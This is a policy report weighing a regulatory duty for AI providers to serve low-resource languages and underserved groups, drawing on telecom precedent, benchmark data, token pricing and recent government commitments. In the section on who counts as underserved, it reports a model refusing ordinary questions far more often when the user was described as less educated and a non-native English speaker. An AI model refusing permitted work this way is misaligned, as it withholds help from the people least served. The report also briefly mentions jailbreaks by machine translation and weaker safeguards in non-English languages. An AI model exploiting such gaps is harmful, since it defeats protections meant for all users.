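# Should regulators require AI providers to serve underserved groups and languages?

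## What a duty to serve is and why AI raises the question

A duty to serve is a legal requirement that a provider serve people it would otherwise neglect. Telephone companies, banks, broadcasters and phone makers have had such duties, usually because serving certain customers cost more than those customers would pay. Regulators now face the question of whether to place a similar duty on AI developers, whose systems work much better for some people and in some languages than others.

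Suppose a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months of treatment and asks an AI model whether they can stop. The correct answer is no, because the standard course lasts six months and stopping early is a main cause of drug resistance. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on this question and others like it, in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two fluent Hausa speakers marked the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer down to -1 for a harmful one. Five small models, which can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, averaged 1.57 in English and -0.03 in Hausa. One frontier model (the most capable class, which users reach over the internet) scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. The study is small, with 128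 answers in all, and the second marker gave the small models a higher Hausa average of 0.18, but both markers found a wide gap between the small models and the frontier model.

Free consumer products also show a gap, though a less consistent one. For *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three mental health questions in seven languages in June and July 2026. One question was about help for suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a Ghanaian language, and a third of its Twi answers cited nothing. Perplexity cited roughly the same number in every language. ChatGPT also cited nothing in 23% of its Japanese answers, and Japanese has plenty of written material, so a shortage of it cannot fully explain the gap.

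According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), governments recognise the need for AI in local languages but do not require developers to deliver it. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025), which argues that people should have a claim to AI access, notes that the European Union's AI Act imposes safety and transparency duties on providers but no duty to offer AI to everyone or at an affordable price. Most experience with duties to serve therefore comes from other industries.

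### The legal instruments

Lawmakers have used several instruments, which differ in what the provider must do and in who pays.

- A universal service obligation is a duty to offer a defined service to everyone in a territory at an affordable price. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), member states must ensure that all consumers can get adequate broadband and a voice line at a fixed location at a price they can afford.
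- A cross-subsidy charges some customers more than their service costs in order to charge others less. The same directive lets a member state require common tariffs across its whole territory, so that city customers help to pay for remote ones.
- A levy fund collects a compulsory charge from an industry and spends it on serving costly or poor customers. The American fund's proposed charge for the first quarter of 2027 is 48.3% of the telecommunications revenue it applies to, according to USAC, the company that administers it.
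- A coverage obligation is a licence condition that requires service to reach a stated share of people, land or places by a date. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), extended mobile licences on condition that at least 99.5% of the country's area has 50 megabits per second from 2030.
- A reverse auction gives the duty to serve an area, and the money for it, to the bidder asking for the smallest subsidy. The FCC, the American communications regulator, held one in 2020 for more than five million rural homes and businesses. Many other countries had used the method earlier, as the Technology Policy Institute's *Reverse Auctions and Universal Telecommunications Service* recounts.
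- A non-discrimination rule forbids a provider to treat some customers or uses worse than others. Net neutrality, which the European Commission (2026) wants to keep in its planned replacement for the 2018 directive, obliges internet providers to treat all traffic equally.
- A disclosure rule makes a provider publish facts about its service. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, as *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

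A company can fully comply with non-discrimination and disclosure rules without reaching anyone new. Lawmakers adopt these rules alongside a duty to serve, or instead of one when they do not want to impose it.

European law also has a test for when a service should be provided to everyone. An older Commission review, which the website EU Monitor reproduces, limits universal provision to services "essential for participation in society and already available to the great majority". The dispute over AI is partly about whether it meets either condition. Under the 2018 directive, each country defines adequate broadband by looking at what most of its consumers already have, and the connection must support a minimum set of online services.

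### Who counts as underserved

Most proposals focus on speakers of low-resource languages. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train AI systems on, however many people speak it. In Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo compares Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but a well-documented written record. Speakers of some dialects are also underserved. Koyejo cites work showing that models can be systematically wrong about African American dialects of English, even though any official list would count English as fully covered. People also mix languages. A commentary from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives the example of a Rwandan mother who is most at home in Kinyarwanda but uses French words when she talks about health.

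Telephone law treats disabled people as a separate group, and the reasons for doing so also apply to AI. The 2018 directive requires member states to ensure that disabled consumers can get and afford special equipment and services such as relay, in which an intermediary converts between a deaf caller's text or signs and a hearing person's speech. A voice-only AI service excludes deaf users much as an ordinary telephone does. For people who struggle with complicated text, *AI for eGovernance* (2026) recommends that governments run all new public content through an AI simplifier, with a readability target taken from cognitive accessibility standards.

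People who are poor or have unreliable internet may be unable to pay for a good model, or to reach one when the connection drops, even if they speak a well-served language. The small models in the Hausa test are the ones these people can run, so the disadvantages of poverty and language compound each other. Education can matter too, even in English. In an experiment reported by MIT News, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused nearly 11% of questions when a short biography described the user as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

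### What a duty on AI providers could require

The simplest duty would require a product to support a list of languages. A regulator could easily check compliance, but "support" can mean very little, and the Center for Global Development's commentary warns that reaching a language is not enough unless people can do something useful with the result. *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) instead proposes requiring developers to include diverse languages in their training data, but this rule would not specify how well the product must work either.

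A minimum quality standard would set a level that a system must reach in each language, such as a certain score on medical questions with no harmful answers. Oladimeji and colleagues argue for something close to this. They say nobody should rely on a model below the frontier for clinical guidance in a language until it has passed a test in that language. Their frontier model's results suggest that a system can meet a high standard in Hausa.

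Parity with English is a relative standard, and its natural measure is the parity ratio, a model's score in a language divided by its score in English. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* tested answers on dental emergencies and found that Google's Gemini 3.1 was correct on 95.7% of questions in English and 94.0% in Arabic, a ratio of 0.98. But a model that gets half the answers wrong in both languages has a perfect ratio of 1, and a developer who improves only the English version moves further from compliance without making anyone worse off. It is also unclear what should be equal. In the survey for *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), the most common theme in the free-text comments was that medical content should stay the same across languages, while the way of communicating it may adapt to the reader.

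Equal price would be a separate duty, because a model can be equally good in two languages and cost more in one. Developers usually bill by the token, a short piece of text, and as Tech Policy Press explains, low-resource languages need more tokens than English for the same content. If a language needs three times as many, its speakers pay three times as much for the same answer at the same price per token. This extra cost is called the token premium, and regulators would have to decide whether an equal-price rule applies to each token or each message.

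A regulator could go further and require free access, at least to a basic version, which would help poor users whatever language they speak. Or it could require developers only to pay a share of their revenue into a fund, which would pay others, perhaps a university or a local company, to collect language data or build the service.

### Why a language is not a telephone line

All of these proposals borrow from industries whose costs are structured differently from AI's. A rural telephone or broadband line costs money for every household it reaches, since each one needs its own cable or a share of a mast. The 2020 US auction of rural broadband subsidies awarded $9.2 billion, according to USAC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*. The FCC put the number of locations covered at more than five million, which works out to roughly $1,800 of subsidy each.

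Most of the cost of supporting a language is fixed. Someone has to collect text and recordings, train the model on them and test the result, which costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or ten million. If that work cost $2 million, for example, it would come to $2,000 per user for a thousand users and 20 cents per user for ten million.

| Customers served | Broadband, total subsidy | Broadband, per customer | Language, total cost | Language, per customer |
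|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $3.6 million | $1,800 | $2 million | $1,000 |
| 200,000 | $360 million | $1,800 | $2 million | $10 |
| 20 million | $36 billion | $1,800 | $2 million | $0.10 |

On these numbers, a language costs less per user than a broadband connection unless it has fewer than about 1,100 users. The cost of a language duty therefore depends mainly on how many languages the law names, and hardly at all on how many people speak them. It also depends on how often the work is repeated. If ten developers each collect the same recordings, they spend ten times what one shared collection would cost. Telephone companies don't duplicate work in this way when each serves a different area.

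The contrast is one of degree. Telephone networks also have fixed costs, and every AI answer uses some computing power, with more needed where the token premium is high. A duty to provide free access would bring back a cost that grows with each additional user.

### Reasons for a duty

Equal citizenship is the oldest argument for a duty to serve, and AI gives it a new form when governments deliver public services through chatbots. *AI for eGovernance* recommends that people be able to complete whole transactions with the state through a single voice interface in their own language, and it cites the Kenyan tax authority's WhatsApp chatbot as a start. Citizens whose language such a system handles badly get less from the state than others do. But the state is also the customer here, so it could put language requirements into its own contracts, as Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat,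 suggests in a piece for CEPA, a policy institute. Equal citizenship alone does not explain why a developer that sells nothing to the state should have the duty.

Some benefits reach people who never use the system. A tuberculosis patient who gets the right answer in Hausa and finishes the treatment also protects the neighbours, and no developer can send the neighbours a bill. Safety works in a similar way. Schlaepfer points to studies in which researchers got past models' safeguards by machine-translating requests into another language. Anyone in any country can try this, so an English speaker has a stake in how well the safeguards work in Burmese. (A duty to test safety in many languages would answer that particular worry without requiring good service in any of them.)

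The economic argument rests on the fixed cost. Suppose that, for the language with 200,000 speakers, good service is worth $15 to each speaker, or $3 million in total, which is more than the $2 million it costs. But if only one speaker in ten can afford to pay, the developer would earn $300,000 and so would not provide the service. Schlaepfer thinks market forces have not produced the needed investment and are unlikely to.

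Market size only partly explains how much work AI developers put into a language. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models for each language on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many as Igbo, with about 31 million. Across languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models (both on a logarithmic scale). Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for a television series, in 2013, when, according to the paper, Igbo and Somali still had no machine translation. The number of models measures effort, not quality, but a small market is unlikely to be the reason Igbo has no more models than Breton.

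Other writers start from market power. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that a few firms dominate several layers of the AI supply chain. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares AI models with electric infrastructure. Utilities traditionally must serve everyone in their territory, so anyone who accepts the comparison could easily argue that AI providers have a similar duty.

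### Reasons against

When a service costs more to provide than it earns, someone has to cover the loss, most likely the provider's other customers. The Internet Society's *Universal Service Needs to Be Fair For Everyone* (2023) warns that a badly designed scheme can make the internet more expensive for everyone, including the people it is meant to help. WIK-Consult's *Universal Service Obligation in electronic communications*, a study for the European Commission, favours keeping the obligation but removing the option of funding it through charges on the industry. It would also limit help with prices to consumers with low incomes or special social needs.

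A duty could also keep new firms out. At $2 million each, a hundred languages would cost $200 million, and a start-up would have to pay as much as the largest developer. WIK's *Implications of basic mobile service requirements on infrastructure competition* adds that the more comprehensive a coverage obligation, the less room companies have to compete by offering different coverage. Regulators can ask less of small or new firms. The 2018 directive lets countries exempt firms with low turnover from sharing the cost. In Germany, according to heise online's *95 Percent 5G Coverage*, established mobile operators had to supply 98% of households in each federal state by the end of 2022, while the newcomer 1&1 had until 2030 to reach half.

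Another worry is that a legal duty would produce service in name only. Occhini and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for language coverage that looks good in the statistics and serves people poorly. A developer required to cover a list of languages might just add machine translation. Koyejo describes tests with Vietnamese in which translated material often made sense word by word but was unnatural and culturally wrong. In medicine, bad service can be worse than none. One of the small models in the Hausa study mostly refused to answer, which at least prompts patients to look elsewhere (though not in an emergency), while others gave fluent and dangerous advice. A law that penalised refusals without testing the answers would push developers towards models that give dangerous advice.

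Finally, the gap may close without any law. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that chatbots' correctness fell by 18% when researchers asked the same health questions in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. In the newer dental test, Gemini 3.1 showed no significant difference between English and Arabic, and ChatGPT-5.2 did better in Arabic and Chinese than in English, although DeepSeek-R1 still scored four points lower outside English. The two tests used different questions, and they are weak evidence about Twi or Igbo because all the languages tested have very many speakers. Occhini and colleagues studied thousands of languages, found that the disparities were growing, and expect them to keep growing without deliberate intervention. However, they measured the number of models, and one large model can serve a language that has no model of its own. The Hausa results are consistent with that possibility.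 If frontier models do become good in most languages, the remaining problem will be that many people cannot afford or reach them, which a list of required languages would not help.

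## How well AI serves different languages and groups today

### Quality in exams and practical tasks

On written exam questions, the best models now do almost as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English, while cheaper models still lag. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* (November 2026 version) compares Claude models' scores in other languages with their English scores on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in 42 languages. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, reached 87.0% of its own.

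The gaps were much wider in Anthropic's late-2025 table and in the mid-2026 version of its *Multilingual support*. The table below gives the newest model of each size that the company listed at the time.

| Model size and language | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (small), Swahili | 64.7% | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Haiku (small), Yoruba | 46.1% | 52.7% | 87.0% |
| Sonnet (medium), Swahili | 87.1% | 91.1% | 96.9% |
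| Sonnet (medium), Yoruba | 76.4% | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| Opus (large), Swahili | 89.5% | 89.8% | 98.3% |
| Opus (large), Yoruba | 78.9% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

Some of the jump in the last column may come from Anthropic's change of test. The two older versions used MMLU, an earlier set of questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. The November version uses Global-MMLU and runs the models at their highest thinking setting. The Yoruba ratio of the newest Opus model rose by 1.4 points between the two older versions, then by 16 points in the November version. Better models probably explain much of the larger rise, but the published figures don't show how much.

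Comparisons within the November table are safer, since every model took the same test. Haiku scores 1.9% lower in Spanish than in English, 6.0% lower in Swahili and 13.0% lower in Yoruba. Fable's gaps are so small that they are hard to interpret. It scores 1.5% lower in Yoruba than in English, but Anthropic leaves out up to 1.7% of the questions for each score because safety filters blocked them or the model did not answer. Anthropic also reports results for only 14 languages besides English, all with many millions of speakers.

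A model can pass an exam in a language without a firm command of it. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked more than 50 models to spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. Professional linguists at their company, the translation firm RWS, wrote sentences that depend on rules English lacks and kept those that were hardest for models. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models erred mostly by accepting incorrect sentences. Ordinary text has fewer sentences this hard, so the result exaggerates how often users would meet such errors, but it matters for anyone who relies on a model to check a contract or a medical leaflet.

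Models differ more clearly in translation. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a test in which models translate a text through a series of languages and a judge scores how much of the meaning survived. In this test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 in high-resource languages and 79.4 in low-resource ones. The runner-up in low-resource languages, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored 64.4, but in East Asian languages the Chinese model GLM-5 narrowly beat Gemini.

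The gap is also larger when the model has to carry out tasks for the user, such as operating other software. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested seven AI agents on the same tasks in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. With three attempts at each task, the agents' success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English, and larger models did not have smaller gaps. Costa-jussà, who works at Meta, attributes 55% of the gap to the models themselves. An exam ratio close to 100% is therefore weak evidence that a model can book an appointment or fill in a form as well in another language as in English.

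### All 24 official EU languages

The broadest recent test of practical language use is a European study, *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026). It had nine models play 14 games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. In one game, Taboo, one copy of a model describes a word without using certain related words, and another copy tries to guess it. Other games involve negotiating over a set of items or finding a route through a map. A program checks the moves against the rules, so nobody has to write reference answers in each language. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games a model finishes within the rules multiplied by how well it does in those games. Each model played 400 games per language (380 in Chinese), for a total of about 108,000 across all models.

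Two of the models were commercial, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The other seven were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Both commercial models beat every open-weight one in every official EU language. The weaker commercial model's lead over the best open-weight model ranged from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish. The table gives scores in English, Irish and Maltese, with the parity ratio in brackets.

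| Model | English | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 91.8 | 84.9 (0.92) | 92.0 (1.00) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (commercial) | 84.4 | 76.3 (0.90) | 75.6 (0.90) |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 40.5 (0.62) | 45.4 (0.69) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 37.8 (0.58) | 64.3 (0.99) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 30.4 (0.45) | 32.7 (0.48) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 32.4 (0.58) | 40.1 (0.72) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 16.9 (0.33) | 34.2 (0.68) |
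| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 19.3 (0.35) | 12.3 (0.23) |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 6.9 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.11) |

Every open-weight model did worst in either Irish or Maltese, and most lost more than a quarter of their English score in both. DeepSeek was an exception and did as well in Maltese as in English. Size does not explain the results, since Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), did worse in both languages than Qwen3.6, which has 35 billion.

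A shortage of text explains more of the difference between languages. Large public collections of web pages hold about 35 trillion words of English but fewer than two billion each of Irish and Maltese. Across the 30 languages, the open-weight models' scores rose with the amount of web text, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be an exact match in order). For the commercial models, the correlation was close to zero. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that Irish and Maltese are not harder for AI than other languages, and that a developer can reach parity in them, though not with public web pages alone.

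The study has some weaknesses. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic translated and checked the game instructions, which may have helped those companies' other models. Native speakers checked only six languages, not including Irish or Maltese, though the instructions in both must have been usable for GPT-5.4 to score so well. Each model was tested only once in each language. Claude's lowest score in any EU language was 70.0 in Spanish, below its score in Maltese. Claude is unlikely to know Maltese better than Spanish, so differences of a few points probably reflect the game materials. The open models' scores fell by far more than that in Irish. Hakimov and colleagues also left out EU-funded models built for EU languages, such as EuroLLM, which might have done better.

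### Price and the token premium

The token premium, the extra cost of languages that need more tokens than English, comes from the way developers prepare text for a model.

1. The developer runs a program over a large sample of text, much of it English, to build a vocabulary of text pieces. The program starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces that often occur together, until it has perhaps 100,000 to 260,000 of them. These pieces are the tokens.
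2. Strings that are frequent in the sample become single tokens, so common English words usually stay whole. Words from languages that are rare in the sample remain in fragments. In Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", *vidpovidalnist*, comes to five tokens with the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o (vid, pov, id, al, nist) and nine with that of Alibaba's Qwen3.
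3. The developer fixes the vocabulary before training the model, and users cannot change it.
4. The developer then charges for every token that goes in and every token that comes out.

The English sentence "Take the medicine every day for six months" has eight words, or about 10 tokens at the average of 1.23 tokens per English word that Ovcharov measured. The Ukrainian translation, *Pryimaite liky shchodnia protiahom shesty misiatsiv*, has six words, or about 15 tokens at 2.45 tokens per word, Ovcharov's average for GPT-4o on Ukrainian news. The token premium is therefore about 1.5, and the Ukrainian speaker pays about 50% more for the same sentence. Comparing tokens per word alone would give a premium of 2.0, which is too high because Ukrainian needs fewer words here.

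Counting whole translated texts avoids that error. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) did this with 124 translations of the same news articles. The median translation needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as the English original, depending on the vocabulary used. Even French needed 31% to 58% more. Khmer, the language of Cambodia, needed 2.4 times as many tokens as English with the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 and 14.3 times as many with that of the French company Mistral.

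These differences show that the premium depends heavily on the developer's choices. Serval, who is promoting a French vocabulary of his own, also built small English and French vocabularies to test how the training sample affects the premium. With no French text in the sample, the premium for French was about 1.8. It fell to 1.17 when a quarter of the sample was French. Adding more French after that helped little and made English more expensive. A real vocabulary has to share its space among many languages and computer code, so the fix will be harder in practice than in the experiment.

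What people effectively pay also depends on how much text a model produces and how good the answer is. Hakimov and colleagues calculated the cost of their games from the tokens used and each developer's list price. Pooled over models, the median language other than English cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower, so a dollar bought roughly 30% less performance. The median model cost 2.2 times as much in Irish as in English and achieved 58% of its English score. However, Gemma-4 gave better value in twelve languages than it did in English.

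African languages show the widest range. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) estimated the yearly bill for a customer-service assistant that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output.

| Language | Premium, GPT-5 | Yearly cost, GPT-5 | Premium, Gemma 4 | Yearly cost, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $182,700 | 1.00 | $20,100 |
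| Hausa | 1.35 | $246,700 | 1.51 | $30,200 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | $338,700 | 2.07 | $41,600 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | $1,345,300 | 2.47 | $49,500 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 8.92 | $1,629,700 | 8.73 | $175,000 |

The script affects the token premium more than the language does. Bambara, a language of Mali, has a premium of 1.98 with GPT-5 when written in Latin letters and 8.92 when written in N'Ko, a West African script. Waiting time grows by the same multiples, because the model produces its answer one token at a time. A higher premium also means that less text fits into a conversation before the model loses access to the beginning.

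Somide's premiums compare tokens per word, so they share the flaw in the Ukrainian example. They are probably too high for languages such as Zulu, which express a whole phrase in one long word. The method makes little difference for Wolof, where Somide's premium is 1.52 and Serval's count of whole texts with the same OpenAI vocabulary gives 1.62.

Somide found no link between a language's token premium and how well GPT-4o handles it. Across 15 African languages, the correlation between the premium and the model's test accuracy was 0.04. Amharic had by far the highest premium and an accuracy of 59%, while Wolof had a low premium and an accuracy of 37%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the finding is relevant to a duty to serve because a quality standard could leave Amharic unaffordable, and a rule on price would not improve the answers in Wolof. Users of free chatbots don't pay for tokens, so the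 premium falls first on whoever builds a local service.

### Safety

The harmful Hausa answers that Oladimeji and colleagues found came from small models. Safeguards can also be weaker in widely spoken languages other than English, at least against stereotypes. In late 2024 IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, brought together 54 experts on language and culture from nine Asia-Pacific countries. They asked four models everyday questions in English and in languages such as Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese, and looked for biased answers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, published in 2025, reports that they collected 1,335 biased answers, 69.4% from questions in regional languages and the rest from questions in English.

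These are shares of the biased answers, not failure rates, and IMDA notes that the testers' language skills influenced the split. The models, which included Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3, are also long out of date. The result suggests that safeguards built mainly in English can weaken in other languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a similar weakness inside small open models. When they made harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in English was mostly faint or absent.

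For most languages, nobody has the means to check how well AI works. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) ranks only 58 of them above the lowest of four levels of readiness for safety testing. The method is somewhat mechanical, since it puts nearly every language missing from a well-known translation dataset in the lowest level. Still, a language without even a few thousand translated sentences is hard to test for safety.

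### Reach

The world has about 7,000 languages, and the evidence so far covers a small fraction of them. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reviews 51 recent multilingual benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), which together cover 219 languages. More than a third of these languages appear in only one benchmark. Low-resource languages have tests for one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for high-resource languages. Thousands of languages therefore have no parity ratio.

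Many languages have no dedicated technology. Of the 6,003 languages that Occhini and colleagues examined, 2,171 had no model on Hugging Face. Even languages with many speakers can have few models. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models, and Chittagonian, a language of Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers and one model.

Language also seems to affect whether people use AI, though the effect is hard to separate from poverty. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries and economies. In countries whose main language is low-resource, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. These countries also tend to be poorer and have worse internet access. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the paper estimates that use would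 have been 12.1% instead of 10.0% if the main language had been better resourced. By that estimate, language accounts for about 2 points of the 11-percentage-point gap.

The researchers estimate that better resources would bring an increase of about a fifth, but the plausible range is 4% to 38%, and two of their four statistical methods could not rule out zero. They also gave each country a single label, which may hide part of the effect. For example, Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as high-resource because French is an official language there, although many of their citizens do not speak it well. Even so, income and infrastructure look like the larger barriers, and a language requirement for AI developers would not remove those.

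Speech is a further barrier that written tests cannot detect. People who cannot read, or who can reach a service only by telephone, depend on speech recognition software to turn their words into text for the model to answer. Software trained mostly on standard accents is more likely to transcribe a strong dialect incorrectly, or the slurred speech of someone who has had a stroke. Even a good model may then answer the wrong question. This can exclude people whose language every developer lists as supported, including English speakers.

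### Whether the gap is closing without a mandate

Developers have made most of this progress without a legal duty. Burkert and colleagues found that the penalty for low-resource languages in translation was shrinking with successive model releases. A small market does not seem to lower the best models' performance, at least in Europe. Hakimov and colleagues estimated the economic output associated with each of their 30 languages and found no relation between it and the commercial models' scores, though the open-weight models tended to do better in the languages of richer populations.

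The token premium can fall without a law. When Meta moved from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4, it enlarged the vocabulary and trained on far more multilingual text. According to Somide, the average premium for Amharic and Tigrinya fell from 9.3 to 3.2. N'Ko has gained much less. Ten of the eleven vocabularies that Somide tested still give it a premium above 8, and Qwen3's gives it a premium of about 6.

Cheap models are also improving, but from a much lower base. Haiku 5.5 has a higher parity ratio in Yoruba than Anthropic's largest model had in the mid-2026 table, although the tests differ, so the comparison is rough. If small models stay a year or two behind large ones, a duty written today might mostly require what developers would soon do anyway. But several of the open models in the European games were released in 2026 and still failed in Irish, which is a reason to doubt this. A hospital that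 must keep patient data on its own computers, or a user without a reliable connection, has to choose from models like these.

There is little sign that most small languages are catching up in the same way. Misra and colleagues found no significant change between 2024 and 2025 in the effect of language on AI use, though one year is a short period. Irish and Maltese are also unusual among small languages because governments and EU institutions publish in them, which gives developers text to train on. Occhini and colleagues found that the number of models per language falls much more steeply after about the 116th language. Nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of a state or an international body, with schools, publishers and administrations that use them. Below it, developers have little text to train on, and better general-purpose models may not make up for the lack.

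## What governments have asked of AI developers so far

Governments have mostly encouraged, and rarely required, AI developers to serve more languages. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 135 countries and found that 47 had a policy framework, such as a law, strategy or guideline, that covered cultural and linguistic diversity. Most of these frameworks promote diversity as a value but impose no concrete obligations. Few countries require developers to train their systems on diverse data or to make them adaptable to different languages. People seldom have a way to seek redress when an AI system discriminates against them because of their language. The data end in September 2025, so they exclude later rules.

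Of the 197 AI frameworks that governments approved between November 2023 and September 2025, 150 were non-binding. The European Union's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections added since the index's first edition, but it contains no duty to serve. Binding rules are rarer in the Global South (broadly, the world's poorer countries), where many speakers of low-resource languages live. When a country there had a framework on a topic in the index, it was binding 22% of the time, compared with 58% in the Global North. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI projects, argues in a foreword to the index that these countries have enough legal skill but too little bargaining power, because they depend on foreign technology that they cannot yet replace.

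New Zealand has gone further than most governments, but its guidance is for its own agencies. The government tells them to assess how generative AI affects Māori, Pacific peoples and ethnic communities, and to consult Māori tribes. This would affect developers only indirectly, when agencies decide what to buy.

### The New Delhi commitments

The largest AI companies have made a voluntary promise about languages. On 19 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at an international summit. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

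One of the two commitments is to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and skills. The other, on multilingual testing, aims to make AI work well in different languages, cultures and practical uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Companies will also work with governments and local organisations on datasets, tests and expertise for underrepresented languages, as Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports.

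In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw called the commitments voluntary and mentioned no deadline, list of languages, minimum score or body that would check compliance. The companies promised to make an effort and to run tests, which is a much weaker commitment than promising a result. If a company tested its model in Santali, an Indian language with several million speakers, and found that the model gave dangerous medical advice, it would arguably have kept its promise even if it did nothing about the advice.

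Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment as "a massive step forward" but worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They work for advocacy groups and university centres that had long campaigned for such testing. They worry partly because they think many existing tests are poor. A health test translated from English, for example, may leave out the questions Indian patients have about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries. They would prefer local experts to help write the tests. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project did this for a set of tests called Samiksha, working with Indian community health workers who know which terms people use and how long an answer they want.

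Bhatia and colleagues also want outsiders to do some of the testing. Some AI companies give researchers special access to their models, but this lets the companies choose their own evaluators. The article calls for evaluators who are independent of the developers, protection from legal threats for researchers who act in good faith, and regular publication of the companies' own results. Publication matters most for judging the New Delhi promise, because without it outsiders cannot know whether a company tested a language at all.

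Anthropic publishes scores by language, but it was already doing so in late 2025, before the summit, so its tables are weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. The tables also leave out the smaller languages that most need testing.

### South Africa's competition inquiry

South Africa came closer to ordering a technology company to serve neglected languages. In October 2023, its Competition Commission began investigating whether search engines, social media, AI systems and online advertising were harming the country's news media. According to the commission's *Publication of the Final Report and Decision* (2025), the inquiry also covered foreign companies whose services affect the South African economy.

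One of its provisional findings, in February 2025, was about Google's advertising tools, which publishers use to earn money from their websites. The tools supported advertising in English and Afrikaans but in no other local language, according to the Press Council's *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market* (2025). A newspaper in isiZulu, the country's most widely spoken home language, was therefore at a disadvantage however many readers it had. The commission proposed requiring Google's tools to support all South African languages. Like Slovenia's law on device languages, the proposal specified a product and the languages it had to support, so it was much more concrete than the New Delhi commitments. The commission also said it might impose a levy of 5% to 10% on search, social media and AI companies if they did not reach an agreement.

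The final report followed in November 2025, after months of negotiation. Neither Bizcommunity's *MDPMI report released; Google commits R688m to SA media* nor Markovitz's *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix* (2025) lists a language requirement for Google's advertising tools among the final remedies. The commission also weakened or dropped other demands.

| Subject | Provisional report, February 2025 | Final report, November 2025 |
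|---|---|---|
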